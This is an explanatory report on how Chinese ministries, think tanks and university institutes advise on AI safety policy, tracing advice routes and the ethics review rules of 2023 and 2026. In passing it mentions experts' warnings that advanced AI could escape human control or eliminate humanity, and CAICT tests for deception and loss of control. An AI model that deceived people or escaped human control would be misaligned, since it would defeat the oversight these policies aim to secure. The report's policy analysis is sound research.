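# How Chinese academic ethics institutes and think tanks shape national AI safety policy

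## Who makes AI rules in China, and who advises them?

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party directives, government regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines. Party and state bodies issue nearly all of these documents, but officials rely on professors, researchers at ministry institutes and heads of state-backed laboratories for much of the content. Some of these experts have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. How much such warnings can change national policy depends partly on the experts' relationship to the officials who make the rules.

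### Party, cabinet and regulators

The party ranks above the state. Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group, set the general direction, and party commissions supervise whole fields such as cyberspace or science. The State Council, the equivalent of a cabinet, runs the government, with the ministries and regulators below it. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, mapped this hierarchy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after Xi and President Trump agreed to hold AI talks in May 2026. He found that almost all of China's AI regulations came from the ministries and regulators. The bodies above them give approval and political direction, and the State Council has issued the big development plans, but they seldom work on detailed requirements.

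Xi seems to have stayed out of the drafting, at least in the early years. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan found that state media did not credit Xi with directing the first AI regulations, though they often credit him in other fields, and that many provisions originated with academics or think tanks.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led on binding rules and has more power over AI models than any other agency, though its main job is controlling online content. It has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and it runs the system that requires developers to register and test models before release. The CAC is also the office of a party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the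 CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026).

After ChatGPT showed how far China lagged behind the United States, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The government never announced this role, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works, but the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023.

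The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was more prominent in the early years, when its expert committee wrote ethics principles. In 2023 the party made MOST the office of a new science and technology commission, and the ministry has since had less to do with domestic regulation. For instance, MOST had pushed for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025.

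Agencies often issue documents together. The research firm Trivium China reported that in May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly published opinions on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Eight agencies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). But the Asia Society's analysis found no Chinese agency that both specialises in judging the risks of the most advanced models and has authority across the fields those risks affect.

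### Laws, rules, standards and soft law

Only China's legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee can pass a law. By default a bill goes through three readings, which typically take six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. China has no general AI law. The State Council adopts administrative regulations, which rank below laws, and the premier signs them.

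Departmental rules rank lower still. Ministries and certain other State Council agencies may issue them with binding force, as NPC Observer explains in *NPC 2023* (2023). The CAC's AI regulations are departmental rules, which can be issued quickly. The CAC published a draft rule on chatbots less than five months after ChatGPT's release and the final version in July 2023.

Standards set technical requirements. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. Nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory standard, but the state only encourages firms to adopt recommended ones. China had nearly 200 key AI standards of all kinds by August 2026, according to an MIIT vice minister cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).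 Even a recommended standard can matter a good deal. Technical standards explain how to run the tests that the CAC requires before a model's release, so a company that wants its model registered has a strong reason to follow them.

Soft law covers principles, guidelines and voluntary frameworks that carry no legal penalty of their own. "Opinions", a very common type of Chinese policy document, are instead instructions from higher officials to lower ones. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*, the State Council addressed its 2025 "AI Plus" opinions to provincial governments and ministries, and they affect companies only indirectly.

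Experts tend to write more of a document when it has less legal force. MOST's expert committee issued its ethics principles in its own name. Under the Standardization Law, technical committees draft the recommended standards. The CAC writes its own departmental rules, though it often brings in scholars from institutes under other ministries. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) allows legislators to invite experts to help draft specialised bills, or to entrust a research institution with the whole draft, but the legislature still makes the decision.

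### Four kinds of adviser

Officials need technical advice. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that CAC representatives reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details when they first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings. The people who advise officials vary widely in how close they are to the government.

The institutes inside ministries are the closest advisers to the rule-makers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT, employs engineers and policy analysts. It tests AI models, has worked closely with the CAC on AI governance and leads an industry alliance, which gives it influence over companies as well as officials. Another MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), has been a small player in AI policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built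 Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found it the most surprising member of CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They suggested that CCID may be there to represent industrial development as a counterweight to the safety specialists.

Government-backed laboratories both build AI and study its risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American research institute IAPS. But it has also published tests of whether models help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Since March 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, has also chaired the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's (BAAI) contribution has come more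 through meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The US government put BAAI on a trade blacklist in 2025, which may make such contacts harder.

University institutes and state academies are further from the rule-makers. Tsinghua University in Beijing dominates this group, and even CnAISDA lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) studies foreign regulation and makes recommendations for China. Its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, deputy head of both, argued for practical cooperation with Washington in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"). Two groups of legal scholars, one at the China University of Political Science and Law and one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, have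 written proposals for a national AI law. In early 2026 both drew attention to extreme risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind that newsletter, is the main example of an independent group. It publishes risk assessments of leading models and an annual survey of the field. It does much of its work with partners closer to the state. In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, and in early 2026 Concordia AI hosted a workshop on AI crises together with I-AIIG, CISS and Western institutes.

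| Body | Host | Leader or prominent member | Main work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Wei Kai, vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group | Policy research, model testing, industry standards | AI Safety in China |
| CCID | MIIT | – | Research and technical services for government, support for industry associations | Singer and colleagues |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Zhou Bowen | AI research, safety tests, risk framework | Asia Society |
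| BAAI | Government-backed institute | Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang | AI research, international safety meetings | IAPS |
| I-AIIG | Tsinghua University | Xue Lan | Policy recommendations, international forums | Singer and colleagues |
| CISS | Tsinghua University | Fu Ying | Security dialogues with foreign think tanks | Singer and colleagues |
| Law group | China University of Political Science and Law | Zhang Linghan | Scholars' draft of an AI law | AI Safety in China |
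| Institute of Law | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | – | "AI Model Law", another scholars' draft | AI Safety in China |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Model evaluation, ethics and governance research | Asia Society |
| Concordia AI | Independent | Kwan Yee Ng | Risk monitoring, reports, unofficial dialogues | Concordia AI |

A few people connect these bodies to one another and to the leadership. Xue Lan, a policy scholar, leads I-AIIG, chairs MOST's expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council from outside. Andrew Yao heads Tsinghua's College of AI and is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said it would eliminate humanity if nobody acted.

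Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads CISS and is honorary dean of I-AIIG. In 2019 she directed work on a set of AI principles. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. He sits on MOST's expert committee and has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of human extinction from advanced AI.

### What "think tank" means in China

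CAICT is called a think tank but is part of a ministry, whereas American think tanks are usually private bodies that try to influence the government from outside. Universities are also tied to the state. Their presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and their research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Within those limits, professors are a main channel for policy ideas, and some advise senior leaders. A Chinese institute's influence therefore depends more on access to officials than on independence. For example, the foreign ministry has little technical capacity of its own and relies heavily on I-AIIG and other outside experts, according to the Asia Society.

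The experts do more than repeat what officials want to hear. In 2023 Sheehan found the Chinese debate on AI regulation unusually lively and open, because the questions were new and fairly technical and ministries had not yet spent decades defending fixed positions. Even so, few participants would argue against party ideology, and a proposal that contradicted Xi's stated wishes had no chance.

This makes influence hard to measure. If a Tsinghua report recommends a provision that later appears in a regulation, the report may have led to the provision, or its writers may have correctly judged where the leadership was heading.

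### Anquan, or why "AI safety" covers so much

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists often distinguish the two, using "safety" to mean that an AI system does not cause harm and "security" to mean protection against attackers. Translators have to choose one word or use both. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* when he calls a CAICT publication an "AI Safety/Security Research Report".

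Officials use the word *anquan* even more broadly. The CAC's long-standing concern is "content security", which means keeping AI output within China's political controls on information. Its 2023 chatbot regulation requires companies to carry out *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues describe as aimed primarily at politically sensitive content. Frontier risk, the danger of very large harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse or loss of human control, is only one part of what the word covers, and for years it was a minor part. When the party leadership called in July 2024 for a system of "AI safety" supervision, it did not specify which risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

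Foreign readers who see "AI safety" in a Chinese document can easily assume more agreement than exists. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls key aspects of the official view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a fair criticism of political censorship in the name of safety, but it applies less to the tests some Chinese institutes run for dangerous capabilities, such as giving advice on making harmful chemicals, because those tests resemble ones used abroad.

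The breadth of the word probably helps experts who worry about frontier risk, since they can add it to an agenda that officials already accept. For example, an earlier version of CAICT's tests checked for things like gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and in February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, its published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new categories.

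## How does expert advice reach Chinese rule-makers?

Much expert advice reaches Chinese officials in private. Scholars send secret memos to party leaders, ministries order studies from institutes they trust, and professors lecture to the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders. The public sees draft rules, final rules and a good deal of commentary, but often not the advice itself.

### The policy funnel

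The most detailed model of how ideas become Chinese AI rules is Sheehan's "policy funnel". Sheehan built it by working backwards. He took regulations that the government had already adopted, broke them down into terms, concepts and requirements, and looked for the earlier origins of each part in state media, scholarship and journalism. The funnel has four layers:

1. Real-world roots. A change in technology, business or society creates a problem, as ChatGPT did in late 2022. Economic and political conditions limit what regulators can afford to do about it.
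2. Xi Jinping and party ideology. The leadership's outlook determines whether officials treat the change as a problem and which responses they can consider. In 2018, for instance, Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.
3. The "world of ideas". Think tank scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over the problem and what to do about it. Many proposals start here, and many die here.
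4. The party and state bureaucracies. For the early AI rules, the CAC got its issues before the party's Central Committee and, once the committee approved, wrote the drafts with scholars' help. Other ministries signed the final version, which won their support and gave the CAC more help with enforcement.

Despite the name, proposals move back and forth between the layers in an often ad hoc process, as Sheehan (2024) described in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. He found most of the activity in the last two layers, where experts have the most room to influence policy.

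The model is biased because Sheehan started from existing rules, so it doesn't show how many expert proposals had no effect. It is also based on the CAC's rules for public-facing online services, and advice on frontier risk may reach rule-makers differently, for example through technical standards.

### The routes

| Route | Who starts it | What passes | Who receives it | What outsiders can see |
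|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reference report | A scholar, or a party office looking for reports | A short secret memo | Party leaders, through the party's General Office | Yearly totals and rewards, rarely the text |
| Commissioned research | A leader, ministry or regulator | A study | Whoever ordered it | Official partnerships, sometimes a public version |
| Expert committee | The ministry that appoints it | Principles or advice | The ministry, sometimes the public | Members and published documents |
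| Standards drafting group | A technical committee | The draft standard | The committee | Drafts and lists of drafters |
| Politburo lecture | The party leadership | A lecture with suggestions | The Politburo | Topic, lecturer and Xi's remarks |
| Public comment | A regulator with a draft | Written comments | The regulator | The draft and the final text |
| Expert interpretation | A regulator or state media | An article or interview | Companies and the public | Everything |
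| Two posts at once | The bodies that appoint the person | Often nothing in writing | Colleagues in both places | The posts |

### Internal reports and leaders' comments

An internal reference report, or *neican*, describes a problem, proposes solutions and names the bodies that should act. In The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, the political scientist Wang Shaoguang traced the history of these reports, which go more or less directly to the leaders instead of passing through each level of the hierarchy.

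The best study of how reports reach China's leaders is *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (2022), by Taotao Zhao of Shenzhen University. It draws on interviews with six officials who compile the reports, nine scholars and three university administrators, all found through personal contacts. Provincial party offices, the Xinhua news agency and selected institutions send reports to the General Office of the party's Central Committee, where staff edit some of them into secret journals for the leaders. A leader who wants something done writes a comment, called a *pishi*, on the report, and everyone concerned is supposed to act on it quickly.

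Most academics had no access to the neican channel, which carries internal reports to officials, until the early 2010s. Party leaders opened it to them because local governments held back bad news and ministries' own institutes tended to defend their ministry's interests. Professors had less to protect, which is one advantage university institutes still have over ministry bodies like CAICT. Some professors were slow to learn about the channel. One told Zhao that a ministry had asked in 2013 for a 3,000-word version of a book. The scholar, who was busy and had never heard of a neican, told the ministry to write it itself.

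The volume has since become enormous. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?*, Zhao and Ke Xiao counted 8,878 reports from Chinese universities in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021. Party and government bodies accepted 47.6% on average over the decade. (The article puts the 2021 rate below that average, but its own totals give 49%.)

The acceptance rate of nearly half overstates academics' influence. The figures cover reports on all subjects, and a report counts even if only a city agency accepted it. Top leaders respond to far fewer reports. One official told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the "core leader" comments on a few hundred.

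Even a leader's comment on a report may have little effect. One of Zhao's interviewees had received two such comments. The first told staff to pass the report to a named official and have a particular department handle it, and ministries soon began an investigation. Little happened after the second, which asked "relevant departments" to study the report.

Scholars still have financial and career incentives to write reports for leaders. Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan, roughly an average academic's yearly salary in 2018, for a report that draws a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Universities may also count such a comment as equal to an article in a leading journal. These rewards go to reports on topics that leaders already care about, so they probably do more to improve advice on existing priorities than to raise new ones.

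Both the reports and the comments are secret, so this route is very hard to study, though details occasionally become public. In 2018 a private think tank in Shenzhen submitted a report that drew a comment from Xi and helped shape the plan for the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Shenzhen's party secretary later talked about Xi's comment in a newspaper interview. Institutes also turn some internal reports into public articles, according to *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, an older study of foreign policy advice. A published article may therefore repeat advice that officials read months earlier.

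### Commissioned research, committees and standards

Leaders also use written comments to order research, sometimes with funding. *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report for the German institute MERICS, gives the examples of a study on urban transport and background material for a speech. Similarly, Sheehan found that between 2017 and 2020, before the first AI rules, regulators asked policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to explore ways of regulating algorithms and deepfakes.

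Officials choose the questions in commissioned research, so an expert can have a large effect on a rule's design without having had any part in the decision to make the rule. The studies are seldom made public, but the relationships sometimes are. For instance, Fudan University's Institute of International Studies describes itself as a key policy research partner of the foreign ministry for 2025–2027 on its page for Zhang and Cai's *Adaptive Political Entrepreneurship in Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

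A seat on an expert committee lets a scholar advise officials more regularly. MOST's governance committee is unusual because it has published its texts, the ethics principles in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021. Outsiders can usually find out who sits on a committee, but not who wrote what, who objected, or whether the ministry considered the advice.

Experts have the most direct control over wording when they join the groups that draft standards, though the technical committee above them has to accept the text. CAICT and industry standards bodies both set standards and check whether companies comply, through testing and certification, as Sheehan noted in 2026. This route is also one of the easier ones to document, because a published Chinese standard normally names its drafting organisations and main drafters in a foreword. The list is often long and includes companies, so it shows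 who took part but not who supplied a particular clause.

### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo holds a "collective study session" about every six weeks, usually with a lecture by an outside expert. It has devoted two sessions to AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the first on October 31, 2018. According to DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), Gao also sat on the committee that advised on carrying out the national AI plan. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second session on April 25, 2025.

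Several other lecturers came from institutions that work on AI policy. People's Daily Online's list of sessions includes Shi Jianzhong of the China University of Political Science and Law, who spoke in November 2025 on governing the online environment, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, who spoke in January 2026 on future industries. The legislature's Standing Committee also hears lectures. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke to it about AI five days before Gao's lecture, according to CCAS's *China-Internal*.

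Experts invited to lecture China's leaders have limited freedom over what they say. Party staff choose the speaker and work on the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. A professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three rehearsals. ChinaTalk concluded that the sessions mostly settle and announce the leader's views, though they sometimes come shortly before new action. An invitation is therefore better evidence that the leadership already approves of an expert than that the expert persuaded anyone.

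The contents are also secret. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reported that Zheng gave a lecture and made suggestions, without saying what they were. The rest of the article is about Xi's speech, in which he said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. He also said AI could be an "international public good".

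Specialists disagreed about whether Xi had taken any of this from China's safety experts. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the "public good" language was directly borrowed from international statements, such as one that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk also suggested that Xi might have picked up the phrase from the scientists, but noted that he used it differently. The scientists had called AI *safety* a *global* public good, because every country gains when one of them reduces the risks. Xi was describing AI's benefits, in a passage about helping poorer countries, and used the Chinese word for "international" rather than "global", so "directly borrowed" is too strong.

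Xi's words on monitoring and emergency response are closer to what the safety experts had asked for. However, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in the DigiChina forum that official documents already contained similar mechanisms, including the 2021 ethical norms and the national emergency plan as revised in February 2025. Xi's speechwriters could therefore have drawn on those documents rather than on Zheng or the Venice statement. But MOST's expert committee wrote the 2021 norms, so if the speechwriters used that text, the idea still came from experts, who had supplied it four years earlier.

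### Public comment, interpretations and double posts

When a regulator publishes a draft rule, anyone may send in comments. The draft sometimes changes a lot before it becomes final. Sheehan called the final version of the CAC's 2023 chatbot rule "significantly less restrictive" than the draft, which had set off a lively debate among scholars and companies. Outsiders can compare the two texts, but they can't easily tell who caused the changes, because scholars, companies and other ministries were all pressing for changes at the same time, often in the same direction.

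After a rule comes out, scholars explain it to the public. The party expects this of them. Official guidance quoted by Grünberg and Stec calls for leading think tanks to interpret public policy in the mass media and channel the public mood. The release of version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework on September 14, 2026 is a typical case. Within two days, a state television interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, was circulating, and 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, reposted it as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Wen explained why the new version listed the risks of AI agents separately. Wen also said that the framework was not mandatory but that regulators could measure companies against it.

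Some advice is given in conversation rather than in a document. Xue Lan, who has one post on MOST's committee and another at Tsinghua, can talk to people in both places. Others move between research and government: Yin Hejun was deputy party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences before becoming minister of science and technology. War on the Rocks listed personal connections and postings to Chinese embassies among the ways foreign policy scholars gain influence. The public can see who holds these posts but not what they discuss. When someone holds two posts, as Xue does, it is also harder to tell whether a proposal is their own idea or one a ministry asked them to float.

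### Which think tanks gain influence?

Researchers broadly agree that it helps to be close to the government, though the evidence comes mostly from fields other than AI. Xufeng Zhu's *Government Advisors or Public Advocates?* (2011) used a 2004 survey of 301 think tanks in 25 provinces and concluded that government connections and a region's strength in knowledge and research both mattered. The survey predates Xi's tighter control of think tanks, but *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, similarly concluded that organisations closer to the party-state are often more prominent in foreign policy.

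A 2022 directory listed 1,928 active think tanks in China. Grünberg and Stec divided the country's think tanks into three types. "Official" think tanks are units inside party or government bodies, and they have the most direct effect on policy but the least freedom in their research. "Semi-official" ones belong to universities or other public organisations and have more say over what they study. "Civil" ones are outside the public sector, have the least direct effect on policy and may struggle to get data. Under this classification, CAICT is official and the Tsinghua institutes are semi-official.

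Ministries can give orders to institutes through the same connections that institutes use to advise them, so close ties don't necessarily bring influence. A ministry institute's wording may appear in many regulations simply because the ministry told it what to write.

Qiaochu Zhang's *Navigating the In-Between Space* (2025) is one of the first studies of the role of Chinese think tanks in AI governance. Zhang compares CAICT and CISS using the idea of "communities of practice", groups of people who do the same kind of work and develop shared habits and knowledge through it. Officials, company engineers and academics each form such a community. People in different communities often misunderstand each other, so someone who knows two of them well can be useful to both.

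Zhang found that both CAICT and CISS act as "boundary brokers", connecting government, companies and universities within China and, in some cases, Chinese communities with foreign ones. They do this somewhat differently, which Zhang attributed to the type of organisation and its relationship with the government. This fits CAICT's ties to MIIT and the industry, and CISS's dialogues abroad. By August 2026, CISS had held 14 rounds of AI talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to CISS (2026).

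This convincingly explains why the two institutes are useful to officials, without assuming that either argues against the government. It is less helpful for deciding who was responsible for a particular policy. A broker may pass on other people's ideas unchanged, and comparing two prominent institutes can't show whether a less well-connected one would have had less effect.

### Four tests of influence

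To judge the individual cases, it helps to ask the same four things of each:

1. Timing: did the expert's text come before the official one?
2. Wording: do the two texts share specific language or devices?
3. Drafting: is there a record of the expert taking part in writing the official text?
4. Difference: would the outcome probably have been different without the expert?

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check, but it is weak because the rewards for internal reports encourage scholars to guess which policies are coming. Publication dates can also mislead, because a ministry may have had a private draft before the scholar published anything, or the scholar may have submitted a secret report long before the public article.

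Shared wording suggests that expert advice influenced a rule only if the wording is unusual. Hundreds of Chinese documents call for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", so sharing that phrase is not evidence of influence. A specific device, such as a register of algorithms or a numerical threshold for danger, is much better evidence, particularly if no foreign law or earlier Chinese document contains it. One example of unusual wording is "deep synthesis", a term barely used before the company Tencent promoted it as a milder name for deepfakes. It later appeared in the title of a regulation. The meaning has to match as well, and Xi's speech and the Venice statement do not mean the same thing.

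The best evidence that an expert helped draft a rule is a list of drafters or a statement by the official body. An expert's own account is weaker evidence, because appearing influential helps an expert's career. Experts who took part may also have had all their proposals rejected.

When people say an expert influenced a rule, they usually mean that the rule would have been different without the expert's advice. Nobody can prove this with certainty, because officials may already have been planning the same rule, other experts may have been proposing it, or officials may have adopted it anyway by following foreign regulation. The case is strongest if officials had been planning something else and changed their plans after the expert advised them.

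Secrecy skews all four tests. They will tend to miss a scholar whose internal report changed a leader's mind, and to favour scholars who publish a lot. When an expert fails a test, the reason is often missing evidence rather than a lack of influence.

An expert interpretation of a rule passes none of the four tests on its own. It comes out after the rule, and it shares the rule's wording because the writer is quoting the rule. Regulators and journalists may ask someone who had no part in writing a rule to explain it, and the rule would read the same if the interpretation had never appeared. Some interpreters did help with the drafting, but showing that requires separate evidence. An interpretation can still change how companies apply a rule, especially a vague or voluntary one.

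## What became of the ethics principles that expert committees wrote?

Since December 2023, binding rules have required some Chinese laboratories and companies to get an ethics committee's approval for AI projects that raise ethical risks. Separate rules for AI followed in March 2026. Much of their vocabulary matches nonbinding principles that scholars wrote between 2019 and 2021, but the review procedure comes from ethics checks in biology and medicine.

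### Three texts without legal force

The government asked for ethical norms before the experts wrote any. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council promised an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, according to MERICS.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the first well-known text, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which BAAI released on May 25, 2019. Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined the launch, as Xinhua reported in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

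Most of the fifteen principles, such as doing good, respecting privacy and avoiding bias, could have come from any country. Two were less common in 2019. One was to encourage research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and superintelligence (AI far beyond them). The other was to avoid a "malicious AI race". The text was only an initiative, and its supporters promised nothing that an outsider could check.

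MOST's expert committee published its *Governance Principles* three weeks later, on June 17. The ministry had set up the committee in March to research policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation. DigiChina listed seven members. Xue Lan was the chair, and the other academics included Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun. Two members came from companies. Yin Qi was from Megvii, which makes facial recognition software, and Zhou Bowen, now director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, was then at the online retailer JD.com. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations.

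The committee's eight principles were addressed to everyone involved in developing AI. They called for AI systems to become more transparent, reliable and controllable, and gradually auditable and traceable. Unlike the Beijing text, they did not mention superintelligence, but they called for research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI". The Beijing text may be the source of this line, since Zeng worked on both. However, the science minister had already said in May that the committee was drafting its principles, so the two texts may have been written in parallel.

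The same committee issued its *Ethical Norms* on September 25, 2021. These were much more detailed, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. For example, suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI and give them a simple way to turn it off, and developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the South China Morning Post that this was the government's first "specification" on AI ethics, and that it had previously issued only high-level principles.

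The 2021 ethical norms were still soft law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that they had no enforcement mechanism or punishments. The committee kept the job of interpreting the norms and invited government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules based on them, according to the full translation in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

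At least one local government has drawn on the expert committee's 2021 norms. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued guidance on ethics review that named the norms among its legal bases, alongside national legislation. The bureau also added the "management, R&D, supply and use" of AI as a category of activity that needs review. The committee used the same four-way division in 2021, and it is unusual enough to show that the bureau worked from the committee's text.

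### From principles to a procedure

The national rules on ethics review came from bodies above the expert committees. In March 2022, the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening ethics governance across science and technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies followed with trial measures on ethics review, which took effect on December 1, 2023. According to the accompanying notice, the party's Central Science and Technology Commission approved the measures.

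The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (full text in CSET, 2025) cover all of science, and much of the text is about human research participants, informed consent and laboratory animals. An appendix lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Four concern biology or medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI or systems that join people and machines.

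Under the measures, MOST also "should listen to" professional advice from the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (CSET translates its name as "Commission") on important questions of oversight. The committee is an advisory body, and the measures give it no power to review projects, hear appeals or overrule the ministry.

MIIT published a draft of separate rules for AI in August 2025 and took comments until September 22, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on trial measures*. The final rules, still labelled "trial", are dated March 20, 2026 in the Chinese text and took effect at once. MIIT announced them on April 3. Institutions have to follow them, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) called them a "guideline" in English. The measures set no fines of their own, but violators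 face penalties under four existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

The final version is closer to the committee's 2021 norms than the draft was:

| Basic requirement in the 2021 norms | Review criteria in the 2025 draft | Review criteria in the 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Part of a general item at the end | Separate heading |
| Fairness and justice | Separate heading | Separate heading |
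| Privacy and security | No heading | Separate heading |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Separate heading | Separate heading |
| Accountability | Separate heading | Separate heading |
| Ethics education | No heading | No heading |

The sixth heading in the 2026 measures is transparency, which the committee included among its norms for developers in 2021. Two of the general principles in the final measures, on privacy and on controllability, also repeat headings from the Chinese text of the 2021 norms character for character. Someone at MIIT may have consulted the norms while drafting the measures, or these phrases may have become the usual way for Chinese officials to write about AI ethics by 2025.

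One change moved away from the committee's principles. The draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final measures require them to assess only the risks of the expected use, though they must also plan how to monitor risks. The committee had warned against misuse and abuse in both of its texts. The deletion is probably the most important edit in the document for frontier risk, because someone who uses a model to make a weapon is not using it as expected. The published texts don't show who asked for it.

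### How a review works

China's 2026 measures on AI ethics review refer back to the 2023 measures, which require an institution to set up an ethics committee only if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The commentary in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* overstates this requirement by applying it to every university, research institution and company that develops AI. The 2023 measures don't define "sensitive", so institutions have some room to decide for themselves what counts. An institution without a committee can hire a service centre, a body that local or national authorities may set up to review other institutions' projects.

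A committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution. The institution pays for the committee and must guarantee its independence.

Suppose a university laboratory wants to build software that can close valves and change temperatures in a chemical plant without waiting for a human operator. The review would go roughly like this:

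1. The project leader sends the university's committee a plan that covers the algorithms, the data, the tests and the expected users. The leader adds an assessment of the ethical risks, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules.
2. At least five committee members meet. Under the heading of controllability, they check whether the software can cope with extreme situations, whether operators can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the laboratory has plans for monitoring and emergencies. They also go through the other five headings.
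3. Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, the committee approves the project, sends it back for changes and another review, or refuses it. A decision needs two thirds of the members present.
4. Approval is only preliminary here, because highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks are on the list for outside re-examination. The university applies to the responsible ministry if it is a centrally run university, and otherwise to the provincial authority.
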